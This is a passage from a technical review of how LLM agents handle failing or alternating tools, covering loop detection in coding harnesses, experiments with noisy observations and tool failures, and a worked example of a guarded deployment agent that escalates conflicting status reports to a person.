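The rule does much worse if the tools alternate quickly. Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and the working one changes after every call. The agent calls A and succeeds. It calls A again, but now only B works, so it switches to B just as A starts working again. That call fails too, so it switches back to A just as B starts working. Every call after the first fails, while an agent that kept calling A would succeed half the time.

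Slower alternation does less damage. The next table shows the long-run share of turns that begin with a failed call when which group works changes after a set number of turns. An agent whose first call fails can still try the other group in the same turn.

| Turns between changes | Agent starts with whatever worked last | Agent changes its first choice after two bad turns in a row | Agent always starts with A |
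|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 8% | 50% |

The latest-result rule is clearly the best of the three when changes are 25 turns apart, but the worst when they are one turn apart. The rule that waits for two bad turns is a debouncer, and it fails completely when each change lasts exactly as long as its waiting time.

Random failures also cause problems for the rule. Suppose A works 90% of the time, B works 60% of the time, and these rates never change. The agent leaves A after 10% of its calls to A, and these are all false switches because A is still the better tool. It leaves B after only 40% of its calls to B, so it spends a fifth of all its calls on the worse tool. It succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that stays with A.

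People face the same difficulty in *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025). Participants chose between two options, one paying off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the odds sometimes swapped. A miss could mean a swap or just bad luck, so participants had to combine several results rather than switch after every miss. They came close to the best achievable performance. Ye proposes adding random tool failures to the agent test next, which would show whether models can do this too.

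### False reports that helped a model solve a puzzle

An agent can get stuck in an old routine when its tools change, but a change in what it observes can sometimes interrupt a routine. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested an agent on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and the other parts may block it. The agent has to discover the right order by trial and error, and succeeds if it moves the last part within 20 steps.

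In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 model chose which part of a puzzle a real robot arm should move. The model received either photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact written description of each part's position. It solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each type of input, but it took 11 steps to reach that success rate with photographs and 15 with the exact description. It misjudged the result of an action 21.7% of the time with photographs and 4.9% of the time with the description.

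Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors were helping. To test this, they gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox described in text and inverted the reported result of each action with a fixed probability, so the model might read that a part had not moved when it had, or the reverse. The inversions changed only the reports, not the lockbox itself. They tested inversion rates from 0 to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 30 trials at each rate.

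With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate peaked at roughly 66%, about 2.85 times as high, when the flip rate was 40%, then fell at higher flip rates.

Zenkri and Brock attribute the improvement to fewer action loops. When the model tries to move a blocked part, nothing changes, so it reads almost the same description as before and is likely to repeat its earlier choices. A false report that the part has moved gives the model a different description to respond to. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate. That share was about a quarter lower at a flip rate of 40%, and rose again with more noise. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69.

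### How far the loop explanation holds

The improvement is probably real. About 20 of 30 trials succeeded instead of 7, a difference that chance would rarely produce, even allowing for the choice of the best of six noise levels. The best flip rate is much less certain. With 30 trials, the result at a 40% flip rate fits a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%, so the peak could easily be at a somewhat higher or lower flip rate.

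GPT-4o probably did not reason better with noise. At a flip rate of 40%, each report is right 60% of the time and carries about 3% of the information in a reliable one. The model did best at this rate, which suggests that more varied attempts were enough to open the box.

The evidence that loops explain the difference is weaker, because a successful trial ends early and has less time to develop a loop. The definition of a loop is also so broad that, by a rough calculation, an agent choosing among the four parts at random for all 20 steps would produce one about three-quarters of the time.

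Causation could therefore run the other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of failed trials and 45% of successful ones contain a loop at every noise level. As success rises from 23% to 66%, the share of trials with a loop falls from about 80% to 60%, which is nearly the whole drop that Zenkri and Brock observed. The correlation could thus arise even if noise had no direct effect on loops. Comparing only the first eight steps of every trial would be a fairer test.

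The robot results fit the explanation only loosely. Adding depth information produced the most misjudgements, 26.8%, yet o1 was slower with it than with plain photographs. The robot and the simulation also used different models, and Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that neither model is state of the art.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports some similar evidence from newer models, which searched a grid for keys and an exit while seeing only the squares around them. Misreporting a moderate share of those squares improved the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse as the noise increased. Each noise level had only five episodes, so one episode's outcome changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

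Falsifying observations is a poor way to break loops, even if the noise works. Randomness in the agent's choices could have the same effect without corrupting its information. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models repeatedly chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often. Gemini 2.5 changed its choice after 1% of losses with the strictest sampling settings and after 51% with settings that made its output more random. A harness could also detect the repetition. Zenkri and Brock did not compare false reports with either alternative.

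### Random failures and the missing test of speed

Random disturbances help less when the model can already do the task well. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to fill gaps in a timetable. Each gap has 25 candidates, some of which look suitable but break a rule that applies to the whole timetable. To imitate an unstable network, the researchers randomly rejected 10% or 30% of tool calls while the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B worked on course timetables.

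Without these failures, the model scored 81.5% on such timetables. A 10% failure rate noticeably lowered its scores at every level of difficulty, and a 30% rate lowered them further. Timetables with many gaps and many misleading candidates suffered most. Longer tasks need more calls, so they have more failures. A task that needs 20 calls has a 12% chance of avoiding every failure at a 10% failure rate, and less than a 0.1% chance at a 30% rate.

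Repeating the call is the right response here, because each rejection is independent of the last. At a 30% failure rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 97% of the time. In Ye's test, repeating a call to a broken group achieves nothing, so an agent that responds the same way to both kinds of failure will get one of them wrong. The benchmark also limits how often an agent can query the candidates for a gap. If rejected calls count toward that limit, even an agent that responds correctly would lose some points.

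No experiment appears to have varied how often a tool or report alternates while keeping everything else the same. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka came closest by varying how often the game moved the agent to another square without warning. GPT-5.2 won almost every episode when it was moved every 10 steps but did worse at some longer intervals, while GPT-5 mini generally did better when it was moved less often. Each setting had only five episodes. Being moved also helps an agent explore the grid, a benefit that an alternating tool would not provide.

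Changes every one or two turns, at which following the latest result loses its advantage, remain untested in the other experiments too. Ye's A-B-A-B schedule alternates at only one slow pace. Each false report in the lockbox and each rejected call in AgentCE-Bench occurs independently of earlier ones, so neither experiment has a regular pattern that an agent could follow.

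## Guards around a language-model agent

A model acts only through its harness, so the harness can guard against a model that copes badly with changing tools. It can count calls, add a warning to a result, ask the user what to do, or end the run. Researchers have tested some guards on language-model agents. Others, such as hysteresis, come from control engineering, and the case for using them on agents rests mostly on proofs and experience with other machines.

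### Repeated and alternating actions

An agent repeats an action when it calls the same tool again with the same arguments. Its actions alternate when it switches back and forth between two calls, such as running the same search and opening the same file. Neither is always a mistake, because a repeated call can return a new result if what it checks has changed.

*TIDE* (2026) defines loops by their effect. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are part of these repeats. An agent whose only actions are five pushes on a locked door has a loop ratio of 80%, because four of the five pushes are repeats.

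In a grid game called FrozenLake, the small models Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B had loop ratios of 63% and 32%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five environments tested. Large models can still loop, though. In household and shopping tasks, gpt-oss-120b spent more than 9% of its actions on loops.

Loops also depend on how the agent plans. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that plan all their calls in advance and replan only when one fails. The table shows the share of questions on which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments. GrailQA and GraphQ ask questions about a database, and this version of HotpotQA combines several questions into one.

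| Model and task | One step at a time | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA with a weaker search tool | 66.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The high rates come from two models. On the four database tasks, the three models other than Gemini repeated a call on at most 3.2% of questions when they worked one step at a time.

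Repeating a call doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. Working one step at a time lowered Gemini's accuracy by 15 percentage points on GrailQA and 17 on GraphQ, but by fewer than three on HotpotQA, where it repeated itself most. Otani and colleagues suspect that planning in advance helps because the agent has to write a new plan after a failure, which steers it away from the failed call. But the agent replans only when a call fails, so it could miss a report that reverses without an error message.

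### Loops that nothing stops

A limit on the number of calls will stop a looping agent if it applies to the part of the program that loops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their program reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

One of the 68 loops was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model's output was empty, the code added the request "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. A proper answer would end the loop, but Hou and colleagues don't count that as a limit because the model might never produce one. They also don't count a cap on an inner loop if an outer loop can keep restarting it. Of the 68 loops, 17 retried after failures, 16 kept making tool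 calls and 14 were conversations between agents.

The scan found faulty code in 47 projects, 0.7% of those scanned, but it didn't measure how often agents get stuck. It leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal, such as those that repeated searches in the planning study. It may also have missed some faulty loops.

A cap on calls is the only guard that needs no experiment to show that it works, because an agent limited to 30 calls can't make a 31st. But the agent may still waste most of those 30, and the cap doesn't improve the quality of its answer.

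### Stuck detectors

A stuck detector tries to catch a loop before the agent reaches the cap. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, which is on by default in that coding harness, looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, four times
- the same action with an error, three times
- three messages in a row from the agent without progress or a reply from the user
- two different pairs of action and result that alternate for six cycles
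- repeated errors because the conversation has become too long for the model.

The fourth pattern covers an oscillating tool as well as an oscillating agent. If the agent repeats the same call and the results alternate between "yes" and "no", the pairs of call and result alternate too. But the detector also compares the agent's written thoughts from one step to the next, so an agent that rewords its reasoning each time may escape detection. A changing detail in the results, such as a build number, would have the same effect.

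Thresholds for detecting a loop vary widely. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes a detector that reacts after two cycles of alternating calls. This detector will catch a real loop sooner than OpenHands' detector but will also interrupt more agents that would have recovered on their own, which is the same trade-off as with a debouncer.

For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The table shows how seven of them handle repetition.

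| Harness | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | the five patterns above | stop |
| Gemini CLI | five identical calls or ten identical pieces of text | stop |
| Hermes | two identical failures | warn the model |
| OpenCode | three identical calls in a row | ask the user |
| Claude Code, Codex, Pi | none | none |

Gemini CLI also uses a model to check for loops at intervals once a request has taken 30 turns. Hermes can stop after eight identical failures, but this is off by default. OpenCode's rule counts only consecutive repeats, so it misses two calls that alternate. Pi's developers deliberately left out a loop detector. The study describes these designs but doesn't measure how well they work. Its copy of Claude Code dates from March 2026.

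*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that compares each call with the last 20 and warns the model about repetition. If the repetition continues, the harness pauses until the user allows the call or ends the run. The argument for the pause is that it stops the model even if the model ignores the warning.

Some models respond to a warning. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, prompts its model to write a summary when the model repeats a tool call. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two continued until they reached the cap on calls. The 14 cases came from only six sessions, with no comparison to show how many loops would have ended without the warning.

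### Reminders change behaviour more than results

In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested such reminders on a larger scale. They built ToolPulse, which monitors a coding agent and adds a message when its actions follow certain patterns. They ran three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, once without any message and once with each of four kinds of message, 1,350 runs in total. The table covers the four triggers that concern repetition.

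| Trigger | Times triggered | Real problems | Real corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in a row | 164 | all, by definition | 20 |
| Same error again, with nothing changed in between | 154 | 110 | 100 |
| Same sequence of kinds of action, three times | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| Recent steps very similar to earlier ones | 1,841 | 1,134 | 699 |

Another model judged the last three rows from the steps before and after each message. Agents almost always changed course after a message about a repeated error. After a message about identical calls, they stopped repeating the call in 80 cases, but in 60 of those cases they repeated a call later in the task.

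The changes hardly affected the number of bugs fixed. Without messages, the agents fixed 101 of 270. With the four kinds of message, they fixed 105, 104, 99 and 103, differences small enough to be chance. The shortest message, which only described the pattern, led to the most fixes and the highest rate of corrections. Advice written by a second model did no better than fixed text. Some agents evidently stopped repeating themselves but still didn't find the bug.

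Some of the corrections may not be due to the messages, because the main experiment did not measure how often agents corrected themselves without help. In a pilot study, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved on immediately in all three cases where it repeated a call without reminders. With reminders, it moved on in 58–89% of cases. The evidence for the reminders was stronger in longer loops. After one such loop, the same pattern returned in 22 of 36 cases without reminders and in 14 of 28 with them.

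Reminders can also interrupt useful work. In the pilot, when a test program was missing, the agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write alternative code and installed the program only after further failures. Agents that fix bugs also cause errors on purpose, to reproduce the fault, so an error alone is a poor trigger for a reminder. Yang and colleagues responded by delaying reminders until a third identical call instead of a second, and until an error recurred with no attempt at repair in between.

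### Training an agent to retry, switch or stop

After a reminder that its approach isn't working, the agent still has to choose another. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on three kinds of customer-service task. In the first, the original tool still worked if the agent retried. In the second, the tool stayed blocked and the agent had to use an alternative. In the third, nothing worked and the agent was supposed to escalate, meaning stop and pass the problem to a person. In all three, each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of failing or returning corrupted data, up to a limit.

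The researchers also gave some models notes on recovery, with alternative tools, rules for retrying and escalating, and estimates of how often an agent recovers from each kind of error. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 402 tasks it had not trained on.

| Model | Tasks completed with faulty tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1% | |
| Trained | 26.4% | 6.3 points |
| Original with notes | 36.9% | 16.8 points |
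| Trained, with notes | 40.8% | 20.7 points |

With reliable tools, the original model completed 64.3%, so even the best combination recovered less than half of the drop caused by the faults. The notes alone helped more than training alone, and they require no change to the model. Most of their benefit came from the fixed rules and list of alternatives, not from the estimates. However, a developer has to write that list for each set of tools.

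The notes helped least with stale and false data, the inputs that matter most here. They raised success from 6% to 31% when a server reported an error, but only from 29% to 32% with stale data, and they lowered it from 34% to 29% with false data. A rule such as "retry after an error" is of little use when the agent receives no error. Adding training raised success with false data to 40%.

The test also made retrying unusually safe. A tool that wasn't blocked never failed more than twice in a row, so an agent that always tried three times would succeed with any such tool. The results also don't show that the model learned to escalate, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it did. Neither the training reward nor the final score included credit for stopping correctly.

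### A deployment agent with an alternating status tool

Suppose an agent has to replace version 1 of a web service with version 2. It deploys version 2 when its status tool reports "healthy" and rolls back to version 1 when the tool reports "failed". The tool alternates between two monitors and doesn't show which one it used. Monitor A always reports "healthy" and monitor B always reports "failed". Each change takes effect immediately, and the agent checks the status again four minutes later.

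| Minute | Version running | Report | Unguarded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | healthy | deploy version 2 |
| 4 | 2 | failed | roll back |
| 8 | 1 | healthy | deploy version 2 |
| 12 | 2 | failed | roll back |

The agent makes 15 changes in an hour. Its record is also misleading. Every "failed" arrived while version 2 was running and every "healthy" while version 1 was running, so a careful reader would conclude that version 2 is broken. The agent created this pattern by taking exactly one reading per change. Ye's instruction to let the latest result decide helped when tools changed every 15 or 25 turns, but it would produce the same behaviour here.

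Now suppose that the harness enforces five rules:

- Record which monitor each report came from and when that monitor took its measurement.
- Take four readings, one a minute, before each decision, and change nothing in the meantime.
- Send more traffic to version 2 if at least three of the four readings are "healthy", but roll back only if all four are "failed".
- Until the evidence is clear, take only steps that are easy to undo. Version 2 gets 10% of the traffic, version 1 keeps running, and nobody alters the database.
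- After eight reversals in the reports, stop and tell a person.

| Minute | Reports | Reversals so far | Agent with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A healthy | 0 | send 10% of traffic to version 2 |
| 1–4 | B failed, A healthy, B failed, A healthy | 4 | hold at 10% |
| 5–8 | B failed, A healthy, B failed, A healthy | 8 | hold at 10% and report the conflict |

The agent can now report that, while version 2 was running, A returned "healthy" four times and B returned "failed" four times. Neither monitor's reading changed, so the apparent oscillation is a steady contradiction between two sources, and somebody should check the monitors. If B's measurements all dated from before minute 0, the agent could reject them as stale without asking anyone.

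The limit has to count reversals in the reports. The agent has not reversed anything, so a limit on its own reversals would never take effect, and the agent would hold at 10% indefinitely.

### What the guards cost

Recording the source and time adds a little text to each result, but the status tool has to supply both. Re-reading adds four minutes to each decision, even when both monitors work. It can also set off a stuck detector, since three identical status calls in a row would make OpenCode ask the user and ToolPulse send a reminder. The harness can avoid this by taking all four readings within a single tool call.

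Requiring stronger evidence for a rollback is the most debatable rule. Suppose version 2 really is broken, A is the faulty monitor, and the service receives 600 requests a minute. If a person responds 30 minutes after the agent's report, version 2 will have served 10% of the traffic for 38 minutes, and 2,280 requests will have failed. The unguarded agent would have sent all the traffic to version 2 for 20 of those minutes, and 12,000 requests would have failed. But if an agent had started at 10%, rolled back at the first "failed" after a minute and did not switch back, only 60 requests would have failed.

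If a rollback is harmless, an agent should roll back on weak evidence and require strong evidence to deploy again. But rollbacks can do harm. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that rolling back a healthy copy of a service can cut capacity just as demand rises. Rolling back could also restore a security flaw that version 2 had fixed. The designer therefore has to set the thresholds for rolling back and redeploying based on the consequences of each mistake, as Compass does for its question-answering service. Limiting version 2 to 10% of the traffic makes either choice less risky, but it requires running two versions at once and slows the release of a good version.

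*ARBITER* (2026) reports the closest test of such an agent, a guarded controller that repairs services automatically. In ten runs with a bad new version, the controller rolled back to the right earlier version every time. In the five runs where the fault used up processing power, the standard automatic scaler added servers up to the maximum. It did nothing in the other five, where the fault only slowed responses. Because the new version was bad in all ten runs, the test didn't check whether ARBITER would leave a good version alone after a false report. The researchers also restarted the controller between runs to clear old records of changes, which would build up in normal use.

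No comparable test covers the rule requiring four "failed" readings out of four, or the limit of eight reversals. The proof that a wide enough gap prevents false switches doesn't apply either, because it assumes small errors in a numerical estimate, and B's report is simply wrong. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and a designer would have to tune them on recorded status reports.

The last rule takes up a person's time, and people who receive too many reports may start to ignore them, as the operators in Shandong ignored their alarms. The harness should still count the reversals itself instead of leaving the decision to the model, since the models that Liu and colleagues tested in AgentAbstain did worst when evidence conflicted. A harness can also require a report before it allows a risky action. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test for agents that maintain online services, the agent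 cannot roll back a deployment until it has reported the incident the rollback is meant to fix.
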